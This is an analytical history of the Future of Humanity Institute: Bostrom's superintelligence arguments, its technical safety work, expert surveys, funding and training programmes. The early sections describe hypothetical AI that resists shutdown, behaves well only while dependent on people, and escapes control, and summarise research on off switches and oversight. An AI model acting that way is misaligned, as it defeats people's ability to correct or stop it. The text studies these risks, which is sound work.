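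The claim about self-protection and resources is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate fewer if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It will calculate more if it becomes more intelligent, develops better technology or acquires more computers, so it has a reason to do those things too. None of this requires a survival instinct or ill will. A modest goal wouldn't obviously prevent this behavior. A machine whose goal was to have exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as checking used up nothing that mattered to its goal. Bostrom credited the basic idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro.

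Bostrom argued that machines with different goals would do similar things. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a philosophy blog, pointed out that he also relied on an unstated thesis, that some of those things would be bad for us.

Together the theses make control hard in two ways. A goal that sounds harmless may still cause harm, because a machine would pursue what its designers specified rather than what they meant. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, quotes Armstrong's example of an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" that might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Good behaviour is also poor evidence of good goals. A machine that still depends on people has a reason to cooperate with them whatever its goals, and Bostrom warned that its behaviour could change as soon as it no longer depended on them. By then it would also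 have a reason to stop anyone from correcting its goals, so the designers might have to get them right the first time.

### Where the argument could fail

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and a reader can accept it and still doubt that anyone will build a dangerous one. To address that doubt, Bostrom argued that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That claim has held up poorly. Companies now train AI models on large amounts of human writing, from which the models learn a good deal about human concerns, and nobody knows how to give a model only one precise goal. This is only partly reassuring, because a system can describe human values very well without acting on them.

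The argument for instrumental convergence also has gaps. Its case for self-preservation depends on the system having a goal that extends into the future. A system whose only goal was to answer the current question would have little reason to preserve itself afterwards. Bostrom also conceded that rivals of similar power would complicate matters in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend". A machine with such rivals might gain more by trading with them than by seizing resources.

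A lot therefore depends on whether one machine could get far ahead of everything else. Bostrom thought this a serious possibility. He treated the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty.

In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a roughly steady rate while people supply the effort to improve it. After what he called the crossover point, the system does most of this work itself, so the effort rises with its intelligence. Growth then becomes exponential if the difficulty of improving the system stays the same, but is steady if the difficulty rises in step with intelligence.

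Brundage collected three objections, each to a different part of this formula. Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, suspected that the difficulty would rise sharply, and that AI might reach a complexity barrier that human brains had already reached. Katja Grace, who later ran FHI's best-known survey, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. Hanson doubted that there was a single quantity to improve. He thought "intelligence" was just a name for having many good mental tools, which come from all over the economy, so he couldn't see how one project would outpace the rest of the world. Brundage judged that Bostrom had shown the matter was worth studying but had not settled it. That seems right, though many readers took a much stronger conclusion from the book.

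### Drexler's alternative

Drexler thought it was a mistake to picture superintelligence as a single machine with a goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 FHI report, he argued that people seldom need such a machine. A firm building a bridge could use one AI system to draw designs, another to test them against wind and load, and another to order the steel. Each would do a limited job and stop. Together they might outperform any human firm, although none of them has the goal of building a bridge. He thought even AI research could work this way, with systems that find better algorithms and hand them to engineers, so the technology could improve very fast without any machine rewriting itself. As Sandberg puts it, this is closer to what engineers and companies are likely to build anyway, and it could deliver the benefits of superintelligence without some of the dangers of agents.

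The problem with relying on separate services is that somebody has to decide what to ask them for and put their answers together. Customers who would pay for help with a bridge project would probably pay more for a system that took over all of it. Anyone with access to enough good services could also combine them into an agent.

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made a related criticism to Ough. He thought Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories, was typical of an outdated style of forecast. AI seemed to him to be heading towards many systems, with no single one breaking out to take over the world. He felt it would be "a little harsh" to call the older view a mistake, because there was so little AI to study when Bostrom was writing, and he accepted that AI might change direction again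 and make the old ideas look right.

As of late 2026, both views look partly right. Bostrom's looks better than it did in 2019, because companies now sell general systems that pursue an objective through long chains of actions, and these systems do a growing share of AI research. But no single system is far ahead of its rivals. Drexler and Baum were right to expect many systems doing jobs that people set them. However, the same general model usually does all the jobs, and customers willingly hand over whole projects, which Drexler thought they would have little need to do.

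### Asking the experts

FHI also asked AI researchers what they expected. It first surveyed 35 people at its January 2011 conference, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a larger survey from 2012 and 2013, which Bostrom used in his book. They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

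Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, sent a survey to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Three of the five authors had FHI posts. They asked a stricter question, about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, later took over the survey, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a repeat with researchers who had published at six venues.

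| Survey | Year of replies | Replies | Even chance of such machines by | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues, first survey | 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 2061 | 5% (median) |
| Grace and colleagues, repeat | 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 5% (median), 9% (mean) |

These dates are not directly comparable. The 2040 figure is a median answer, while the later ones come from averaging curves fitted to each person's replies, and they concern a more capable machine. The 2023 survey is better compared with a similar one from 2022, which gave a date of 2060. The 2023 date was 2047, 13 years earlier, and ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

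The earliest of the three surveys also had the most unusual sample. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, noted that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, drawn from a list of the 100 most cited. Another 115 had attended conferences that Müller or FHI had organised or hosted. The mix of respondents affected the answers about danger more than the dates. Participants in the AGI conferences gave an existential catastrophe a 24% chance on average, compared with 8% among the most cited researchers. The median dates for the two groups were 2040 and 2050 respectively.

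In 2023 the researchers also asked separate groups about extinction. The 1,321 people asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power gave a median of 5%. Another 661 were asked for the probability that a human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second number should be no higher than the first. Wording also affected forecasts of when human-level machines would arrive. People who named a year for a given probability expected them in 17 years, while people who gave a probability for a given year expected them in 34. The answers show that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but they do not measure how great it is.

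They are also dated, since even the latest replies are from the autumn of 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a newer figure for extinction, from an audience at Harvard that was asked a version of the 5% question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, but the respondents had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and this was not a survey of experts.

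### The technical work, and who did it where

Much of FHI's technical research was about the off switch. Suppose a machine gets 100 points if it finishes its task and none if someone shuts it down. It then has a reason to disable the switch. In a 2010 report, *Utility Indifference*, Armstrong proposed giving the machine, on shutdown, the points it would otherwise have been expected to earn. The machine would then have no reason to resist shutdown, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working. *Corrigibility* (2015), which Armstrong wrote with Yudkowsky and two others, examined problems of this kind in machines that accept correction, but did not provide a full solution.

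*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which Armstrong wrote with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, dealt with systems that learn by trial and error. If people keep stopping a robot whenever it goes outdoors, it may learn to avoid going outdoors, even though the interruptions had nothing to do with its task. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one common learning method is already unaffected by such interruptions in the long run and that another needs only a small change. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also studied "oracles", AI systems that people would isolate and use only to answer questions. Bostrom concluded in *Superintelligence* that even these could be dangerous.

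In *Trial without Error* (2017), Owain Evans and his colleagues had a person watch an AI system learn to play Atari video games and block any move that would lead to a disaster. After about four hours, they trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions and take over. It prevented every disaster when disasters were easy to recognise, but only some when they were not, partly because the game-playing system came across situations that the second program classified wrongly. The experiments were small, but they tested an idea about oversight on a real learning system. Sandberg says FHI published at AI conferences partly to answer practitioners who doubted that there was any science in AI safety.

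Two better-known achievements need more careful attribution. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of an AI system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the system is trained to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. Ough writes in his book that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano helped to create the method "after a period at FHI", while his earlier magazine version, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, names only Leike. The book's wording is accurate but easy to misread, because the main paper came out in 2017, when Leike was at DeepMind and Christiano at OpenAI. FHI can claim little more than having employed or hosted people who went on to do this work. Sandberg's survey of FHI's technical safety research cites no paper by Leike.

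FHI has a stronger claim to TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. Its 817 questions are ones that people often get wrong because of a myth or misconception. In the original paper, the best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse, presumably because they had learned the myths better. Evans was still at FHI when the paper appeared in 2021. Ough credits it to him and two research scholars, but his co-authors were Stephanie Lin at Oxford and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI.

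### Did the book speed up what it warned about?

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and some of its keenest readers went on to build advanced AI. Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up investment programme, called it "the best thing I've seen on this topic" in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015). He also repeated the book's main point, that a machine needn't be evil to wipe us out, because resources that people are using could help it achieve most goals. In December 2015 he announced OpenAI with Elon Musk, who had also praised the book and was by then one of FHI's donors.

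Their reasons sound like those of people who had read Bostrom and drawn the opposite conclusion. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which Musk said that some people favoured many AIs and others a few, and that "probably many is good". Spreading the technology looks like a remedy if the danger is one machine that dominates everyone, but it also adds another competitor. In FHI's model of AI races, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, winner-takes-all competition pushes developers towards haste. Bostrom had also written a paper on information hazards, true information that does harm when it spreads.

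There are several reasons to doubt that *Superintelligence* did much to speed up AI development. Hassabis and his partners had started DeepMind before the January 2011 conference, more than three years before the book came out. Better hardware and learning methods would have attracted investors without the book. Praising a book is weak evidence that it changed what the reader did. Training from human feedback may be the better example of safety researchers speeding up AI development, since it helped turn language models into products that people wanted to use, but most of that responsibility falls on the companies that developed it.

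Ough raises the charge himself, saying that chief executives such as Altman might be "less alive" to the power of AGI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Bostrom said it was "too early to tell" whether FHI as a whole had done good, borrowing a famous comment on the French Revolution. He added that if it is better for humanity to be able to think and deliberate about these things, FHI had certainly helped. That is a rather weak reply to Ough's charge, which concerns what some readers did after they had deliberated. Altman's praise does not settle whether OpenAI would have existed without the book. If it would have, the book's main effect on the company was to warn its founders, but if not, Bostrom helped start the race he feared.

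## How the Institute was paid for

*Superintelligence* changed FHI's finances. Before the book came out, the institute relied on academic grants and modest sums from the Oxford Martin School, a reinsurance company and a few private donors. Afterwards it attracted much larger gifts from people worried about AI, and by 2020 it had money that it could not use to hire staff.

The table lists the Institute's known funders. Most of the amounts before 2016 come from a footnote in Sandberg's report, and most of the later ones come from Open Philanthropy's list of its grants. *Future of Humanity Institute*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, is the source for including the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

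| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–12 | £1.3m | Start-up grant and extensions |
| European Union | 2006–08 | Not known | ENHANCE, with set reports to deliver |
| Oxford Martin School | 2012–14 | £1.2m | Long-range technological change and its social effects |
| A private donor | 2012–14 | £225,000 | Supplement to the previous grant |
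| Amlin | 2013–16 | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Not known |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m | An AI strategy centre shared with Cambridge, and smaller projects |
| European Research Council | By 2017 | €2m | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| Leverhulme Trust | From 2016 | Not known | Part of a joint AI research centre |
| Open Philanthropy | 2016 | $115,652 | Hiring a biosecurity researcher |
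| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | General support, mainly reserves |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.4m | Named programmes, partly conditional on hiring |
| Open Philanthropy | February 2020 | $939,263 | Doctoral students |
| Open Philanthropy | May 2020 | £1.3m | Future research scholars |
| Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $3.1m | Early-career programmes, over two years |
| Open Philanthropy | August 2021 | $30,000 | A survey of economists |
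| Open Philanthropy | November 2021 | $400,000 | Administration, paid through another charity |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | By 2022 | Nearly $250,000 | Not known |

The list is probably incomplete. For example, FHI had an Alexander Tamas Fellowship and an AI safety initiative of the same name, and the £760,000 may or may not include the money for them. Sandberg also recalls many small gifts from members of the public who contacted the university unprompted.

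### Checking the early figures

According to Sandberg, 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The amounts he gives roughly match these shares. The School's two grants add up to £2.5 million. If the £225,000 supplement is part of the £760,000 from private donors, the total is £4.16 million and the shares are 60%, 22% and 18%. If it is separate, the shares are 57%, 21% and 22%.

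But these can't have been FHI's only sources of income. Sandberg's percentages are best read as a breakdown of FHI's patrons, because they leave out every academic grant. Open Philanthropy (2017) put FHI's income at about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants, while Sandberg's three sources average only about £400,000 a year. Adding the European Research Council and Future of Life Institute awards would cut the School's share to a little over a third, although FHI had to share some of the award money with Cambridge and spent some of it after 2016.

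### What the early funders wanted

The School asked for the least. Its first grant and the extensions came to roughly £200,000 a year. The second round, worth at least £400,000 a year, paid for a programme on the impacts of future technology. As part of that programme, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over different occupations, and concluded that 47% of American jobs were at risk. Sandberg calls the figure "widely cited (and misunderstood)". It estimated what machines might become able to do, but many people took it as a forecast of unemployment.

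Academic grants were more demanding. A public funder pays for a project that its reviewers have approved, which is why FHI spent much of its first years on ENHANCE. Such grants could pull FHI away from its own priorities, but the European Research Council paid for research that FHI would surely have wanted to do anyway. The project was about how to make decisions when nobody can assign sensible probabilities, and whether there is a better guide than the precautionary principle, the rule that one should avoid an action until it is shown to be safe.

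Amlin was a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. Its grant started what Sandberg believes was the first collaboration with industry in the history of Oxford philosophy. FHI already had a link to the insurance business through Peter Taylor, a research associate who had started the Lighthill Risk Network to bring scientific knowledge of risk to insurers.

Amlin was worried about catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible hurricanes or earthquakes and estimate the damage each would do to the property an insurer covers. Insurers use the results to set prices and decide how much money to hold in reserve. The models are complicated and imperfect, and firms across the industry use the same leading ones. Amlin wanted to know whether this shared reliance on imperfect models could cause a collapse like the financial crisis of 2007–8.

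Suppose ten insurers cover the same coast, and any model has a 10% chance of badly underestimating hurricane losses there. If each firm uses its own model and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten set their prices too low is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, the chance is 10%. On average, one firm underprices in either case, so sharing a model doesn't make any one firm look less safe. But a single storm could bankrupt all of them, and their reinsurer would receive all the claims at once. A firm that switches to an unusual model to protect the market may also end up with a worse model.

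FHI and Amlin studied the biases of people who use such models and the way beliefs spread through the industry. In 2015 they produced a scoring system for systemic risk. The subject was closer to FHI's interests than it sounds. Ord and his colleagues had already studied flawed safety analyses, and the Amlin work asked what happens when everybody relies on the same one. (Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but in insurance they make things worse.)

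Still, Sandberg admits the research was "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it over to a collaboration with another Oxford institute. Ough describes it as work FHI had to do in return for funding, but adds that Sandberg found it fascinating.

### How much did Musk pay?

Musk's money reached FHI through the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit whose president was Max Tegmark, Bostrom's co-author on the collider paper. In January 2015 Musk attended its conference on AI in Puerto Rico and pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants, and the Future of Life Institute announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that 37 of them would share about $7 million.

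The largest award was $1.5 million for a research centre on AI strategy, led by Bostrom. FHI shared it with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) described it as a £1 million grant to the two together. Sandberg's figure of $1.8 million for FHI's researchers probably combines this shared grant with smaller ones for projects by Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt.

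Musk provided only part of this money. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the organisers received more good proposals than his money would cover, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Musk therefore funded a little over four-fifths of the round. If each award drew on the two sources in the same proportion, he contributed about $1.5 million of the $1.8 million, and some of that went to Cambridge.

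"Musk-backed" is therefore a fair description of the 2015 AI centre, but a misleading one for FHI. Open Philanthropy gave the institute more than thirteen times as much. Musk also didn't choose FHI himself, since the awards went through academic review. The university evidently enjoyed the association at the time, because it named Musk in its headline and mentioned Open Philanthropy only in the text. Ough writes that Musk's enthusiasm later became a "reputational hazard" for FHI, which seems out of proportion to the fairly modest sum involved.

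### Open Philanthropy arrives

Open Philanthropy's first large grant to FHI, in March 2017, was for £1,620,452. FHI planned to add £1 million of it to its reserves, which stood at about £327,000, and to spend the rest on junior staff. Academic grants arrive unpredictably, so an institute that depends on them may have to make a job offer conditional on a grant application succeeding. It may also lose someone whose grant runs out a few months before the next one starts. With a little over a year's spending in reserve, FHI could make firm offers and keep staff on between grants.

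Open Philanthropy also published its doubts about the grant. Nick Beckstead, who investigated it, thought highly of Bostrom and considered *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant output. But much of FHI's best work seemed to come from Bostrom, who already had funding and gave junior researchers little guidance, so the good FHI did might grow much less than proportionally with more money. Beckstead also thought FHI had limited policy experience and limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology.

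A year later Open Philanthropy offered about eight times as much. The largest parts of the new award were for a training programme under Cotton-Barratt and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. This may have partly addressed Beckstead's worry, because these teams would have their own leaders.

### The 2018 grant

The Future of Humanity Institute announced a grant of up to £13.3 million, the largest in the history of the Faculty, with £6 million up front and the rest dependent on hiring. Bostrom compared humanity's technological power to a galloping stallion and its wisdom to an unsteady foal, and called the money "a nice apple specifically for the foal". According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the money would cover the Research Scholars Programme until 2021 and full funding for up to eight graduate students.

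Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's support as "generous and unrestricted", which is accurate for 2017, but the 2018 support came with conditions. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes a series of awards over three years for AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy (the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term prospects). FHI wanted to work on all of these, so the limits on subject matter can't have hurt much. The condition on hiring was a bigger restriction, because the Faculty controlled appointments.

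Open Philanthropy stated the maximum in pounds and the amount it had committed in dollars, so a quick reader could easily think that nearly all the money had been committed. Good Ventures, the foundation that funded the grant alongside Open Philanthropy, published an earlier version of the figures. The conversions below use a rate of $1.30 to the pound.

| Date | Maximum | Committed so far |
|---|---|---|
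| October 2018 | £13.3m | £6m |
| September 2019 | £13.33m | $12.07m (about £9.3m) |
| January 2021 | £13.43m | $12.25m (about £9.4m) |

Open Philanthropy initially committed £6 million and had added more than £3 million by September 2019, presumably because recruitment was going well. Over the next 16 months the total rose by only $184,000. By January 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed about 70% of the maximum, and roughly £4 million still depended on FHI hiring people.

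Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020, but Open Philanthropy recorded no change to the grant between September 2019 and December 2020. Recruitment under this grant may have stalled before the formal freeze, which would fit Sandberg's complaint that the Faculty had too little administrative capacity to hire people even before it stopped hiring. But FHI may already have filled its planned posts, and the pandemic slowed recruitment generally. Open Philanthropy also made separate grants for doctoral students and research scholars in the first half of 2020, which may have met needs that the 2018 grant would otherwise have covered.

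### The unspent balance

Sandberg says that "a large part" of the 2018 grant remained unspent, and blames the Faculty's limited capacity and then its freezes. He gives no figure. If he was counting from the grant's maximum of £13.3 million, some of the unspent money probably never belonged to Oxford, because Open Philanthropy had not committed it.

One anonymous commentator online put FHI's bank balance in 2020 at £10 million or more. This figure was inferred from Sandberg's remark and the headline size of the grant, not from accounts, and is probably too high. The committed part of the 2018 grant, the reserves from 2017 and the two grants of early 2020 add up to less than £13 million. To have £10 million left at the end of 2020, FHI would have had to spend under £3 million of this in two and a half years, while it had up to 40 staff. Other grants paid some of those people, but are very unlikely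 to have paid nearly all of them. A balance of several million pounds is plausible.

It is not clear what happened to this money. Some of it presumably paid the researchers who stayed until 2024. Universities often return unspent gifts to the donor or agree a new use for them, and either could have happened here. Open Philanthropy's page on the grant has no updates after January 2021, three years before FHI closed.

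Open Philanthropy kept giving after the freeze began. In 2021 it awarded another $3.1 million, through the university, for early-career programmes that depended on bringing in new people. The $400,000 for administration, which Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* dates to November 2021, instead went through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that supported effective altruist projects. It was the only one of the eight grants specifically for administration. Open Philanthropy's short description of the 2018 award mentions research, training and recruitment, but not staff to process the contracts. Some of that money might have done more good if it had been spent on the Faculty's personnel office.

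### A foundation of its own

FHI also had a British fundraising charity outside the university, the Future of Humanity Foundation. Its founders incorporated it in March 2020, before the date Ough gives for the freeze, and the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation* gives its registration date as 23 November that year. Its purposes included supporting FHI and other projects on humanity's long-term survival.

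Bostrom chaired the trustees. The others were Tanya Singh, who ran FHI's operations; Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute; Malo Bourgon; and Beckstead. Beckstead's position was a little awkward because he had investigated FHI's two largest grants for its biggest funder, Sandberg lists him as an author of FHI's policy reports, and he now helped to run a charity that raised money for FHI. There is no sign that anyone acted improperly, and a committee had taken over the later decisions on FHI's grants.

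The Foundation stayed small. In the year to March 2022 it had an income of £270,351 and spent £72,821, according to the Charity Commission. The Foundation's accounts are now more than two years overdue.

FHI does not seem to have had its own American charity, and it would hardly have needed one, because Oxford already had Americans for Oxford, which passes on gifts from the United States. According to Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support*, Open Philanthropy used it to pay £2.4 million to the Global Priorities Institute, the other longtermist institute in the Faculty.

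### One donor and no endowment

Open Philanthropy's eight grants total $20.4 million, or roughly £16 million. That is about two-thirds of the money FHI is known to have received, and the great majority of what it raised after 2016. Much of the grant money came from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who set up Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna.

FHI avoided the usual danger of relying on one donor, which is that the donor loses interest. But a donor can also influence research without giving orders. In 2017 Open Philanthropy said one of FHI's strengths was that its researchers had "values aligned with effective altruism". Such a funder would naturally like this, but it gives some support to Cremer and Kemp's worry about funders. FHI had little chance to diversify later, since the most promising new source, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, lost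 his fortune in 2022.

When FHI depended on academic grants, it had to produce the kind of papers that a philosophy faculty respects. Funding with fewer obligations let it do the work it thought most important, but also removed one of its reasons for keeping its hosts happy. Ough suggests that FHI and the Faculty grew further apart in how they judged research as this funding came in.

The model's main weakness was that FHI could raise money but could not employ anyone. Open Philanthropy sensibly didn't want to pay for empty posts, and it could spend whatever FHI failed to claim on something else. But its hiring condition meant that every delay in recruitment also delayed FHI's funding. Outside charities could help with expenses but could not create jobs at Oxford, and in 2020 the university found even a donor's offer to pay for pandemic forecasting too complicated to accept.

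An endowment would have been safer, but FHI was never close to having one. At a payout of 4% a year, covering the £1 million FHI spent in 2017 would have taken an endowment of £25 million, which is about as much as FHI is known to have raised in total. A smaller endowment might have paid for two or three permanent posts. Those would not have lapsed when the Faculty stopped renewing contracts, but the Faculty would have had to agree to create them.

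## The Research Scholars Programme

FHI used part of its new money to train its own recruits. Sandberg recalls that plenty of people applied for its jobs, but that they were often too attached to a narrow topic and too little interested in connecting their work with other people's. Young academics get ahead by knowing one subject well, and doctoral students usually have to pick that subject before they have seen much else. The Research Scholars Programme, which the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt led from its launch in 2018, paid people to spend two years exploring before they settled on a subject.

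### The design

*Research Scholars Programme*, the Future of Humanity Institute's page for applicants, described the post as "somewhere between a research degree, a residency, and a research fellowship". Scholars had to choose their projects by thinking about long-term consequences, but the projects could be almost anything. A scholar might write papers, build software, advise a government or run a summer school, as long as they spent some of their time on research.

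Most of the structure was optional. Four times a year, scholars could take on a six-week project under a supervisor. In the second year, they spent three to six months on a major project that would ideally produce something useful. They met a personal adviser every fortnight and reviewed their progress each quarter with an advisory board they had chosen. FHI expected them to learn more from the people around them than from these projects and meetings, and was happy for them to leave early for a better opportunity.

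Applicants listed questions they were curious about and projects that might be valuable, then described two of the projects in more detail, including their biggest worries about each. FHI set the most promising applicants a trial task and interviewed a shortlist. It wanted people who read across several fields for pleasure, habitually thought in numbers and about the long term, and would start things without waiting for instructions. It discouraged people who already knew what they wanted to work on, because a PhD would probably suit them better.

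Rose Hadshar, who managed the programme, told one enquirer that some otherwise good applicants failed because they described the value of their ideas too narrowly, without discussing the long term, or ignored what might go wrong. So FHI did select against the fault that Sandberg describes.

FHI required no particular degree, although it expected most scholars to have a technical background. Sandberg complains that for other posts the university's preference for conventional academic careers sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. The programme seems to have given FHI more freedom in hiring, and he calls its junior researchers a "promising and diverse cohort".

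### Numbers and cost

Hadshar gave the intake figures in replies to readers of *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (Hadshar, 2020). The table lists them alongside those for the summer fellowships.

| Intake | Applicants | Places | Share who got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars, first cohort (2018) | About 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Scholars, second cohort | About 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Scholars, third cohort | Not known | 8 planned | Not known |
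| Summer fellows, 2019 (under another charity) | About 90 | 11 | 12% |
| Summer fellows, 2020 | About 300 | 27 | 9% |

Competition for the scholars' posts was slightly less fierce than these figures suggest, because a few people turned down offers. Hadshar recalled that just under half of the scholars had known nobody on the selection committee, and that about half of the rest had spoken to her only once. That leaves roughly a quarter whom the selectors knew better. One member of the first cohort, who came from an effective altruist organisation in Berlin, knew none of the other eight well and had never heard of four of them. The programme evidently did more than give jobs to friends, although scholars who had never met the selectors could still have belonged to the same movement.

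Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* (2020) is the best guide to the programme's cost. It records two grants in May 2020, totalling £1,298,023, for hiring future scholars. If the grants were for the eight people FHI planned to take that autumn, each scholar cost about £162,000 over two years, or £81,000 a year. Besides salaries, this presumably also covered pensions, university overheads and travel. The cost per scholar was lower if FHI meant the money for more than one intake.

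### What the scholars thought

Hadshar's post consists mostly of answers from about 11 of the first 19 scholars. She chose and lightly edited the answers, and warned that the sample probably wasn't representative. Several scholars said they liked the freedom most, and one called joining the programme the best career decision available at the time.

Freedom was also the most common complaint. One scholar who had trained in mathematics found it harder than expected. In mathematics, a supervisor had suggested which theorem to aim for, and the scholar could tell whether a proof worked. At FHI, the scholar could use any method from any discipline, but often could not tell whether a paper was good or whether progress was fast enough. Another scholar, one of the few philosophers, felt isolated and wanted more senior people to learn from. Open Philanthropy had worried in 2017 that Bostrom gave junior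 researchers little guidance, and the advisers and project cycles evidently solved only part of that problem.

The programme set out to make researchers less insular, but one scholar reported giving fewer talks and going to fewer conferences than in two years at a previous job, because there was little incentive to deal with anyone outside FHI. Another respondent said the programme had helped "much more with personal growth and 'soft skills'" than with career or altruistic impact.

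### Doctoral students and summer fellows

In 2018 FHI also began to fund doctorates (DPhils) for students whose research was close to its own. Sandberg says the students came from nearly every division of the university, in subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. A student's own department would normally handle admission and supervision, so the scholarships let FHI bring in the kind of people it found hard to employ through a philosophy faculty. FHI also had doctoral affiliates with funding from elsewhere. Ondrej Bajgar, one of the first scholars, became an affiliate when he started a doctorate funded by a research council and DeepMind.

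The summer fellowship was for people who could spare only six weeks. FHI took it over from the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that no longer wanted to run it. A reader of *My experience on a summer research programme* (Sevilla, 2019) commented that the charity's version was unpaid, offered little supervision and did not normally lead to a job, and worried that students would overestimate how much it could help their careers. FHI paid its fellows stipends and found mentors for 24 of the 27.

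The 2020 fellowship took place online because of the pandemic. Nearly half of the fellows worked on AI governance, and the others worked on a wide range of topics. Nithin Sivadas, a doctoral student in electrical engineering, studied the statistics of threats to past civilisations. Jonas Sandbrink, a trainee doctor, examined the security risks of vaccine technology.

Its organisers, Hadshar and Eliana Lorch, surveyed the fellows afterwards. The *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* is the fullest evaluation of any FHI training scheme, and it is unusually candid. Asked how the fellowship compared with what they would otherwise have done, fellows gave it 8.6 out of 10 on average. The median fellow already knew five people to ask for advice on long-term questions, and met six more. Fellows most valued mentoring and introductions to FHI's researchers. They placed almost no value on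 a virtual office, which the organisers thought had got in the way of the fellows' own, livelier attempts.

Fifteen fellows had some difficulty with their mental health during the six weeks, and four said the fellowship had contributed, for example by leaving them unsure what would count as success. Thirteen said it had supported them. By the organisers' estimates, selection, administration, mentoring and meetings took other people a total of 700 to 760 hours, or about 27 hours for each fellow.

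The organisers concluded that the fellowship had been worthwhile but not clearly "an outstanding success", and thought that the smaller 2019 version had produced a higher proportion of clear successes. They also admitted that they had not offered a way to give anonymous feedback, which probably made the results look better. The comparison with what fellows would otherwise have done is also weak because it depends on each fellow's guess about how they would have spent the summer, and many of the alternatives in the summer of 2020 were unusually bad. The organisers planned to survey the fellows again after six months and perhaps after two years, but do not seem to have published any results.

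### Short contracts

The scholars had two-year contracts, in line with FHI's general policy of hiring people for short posts and giving extensions to only about 30% of them. Sandberg says the policy let FHI take risks on unusual candidates, attracted people who loved the work and deterred "careerists".

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected to that last claim. He accepted that short contracts can be a good way to try out junior researchers, but pointed out that they also exclude mid-career academics, especially those with families, who could contribute a lot but would never give up a permanent post for a temporary one, and who are not necessarily careerists. Chappell is surely right. A lecturer of 45 with two children would have had to swap a secure job for one with perhaps a three in ten chance of lasting beyond the first contract. The policy may partly explain why some scholars wanted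 more senior people to learn from, although the Faculty's reluctance to appoint senior people from other disciplines must have contributed too.

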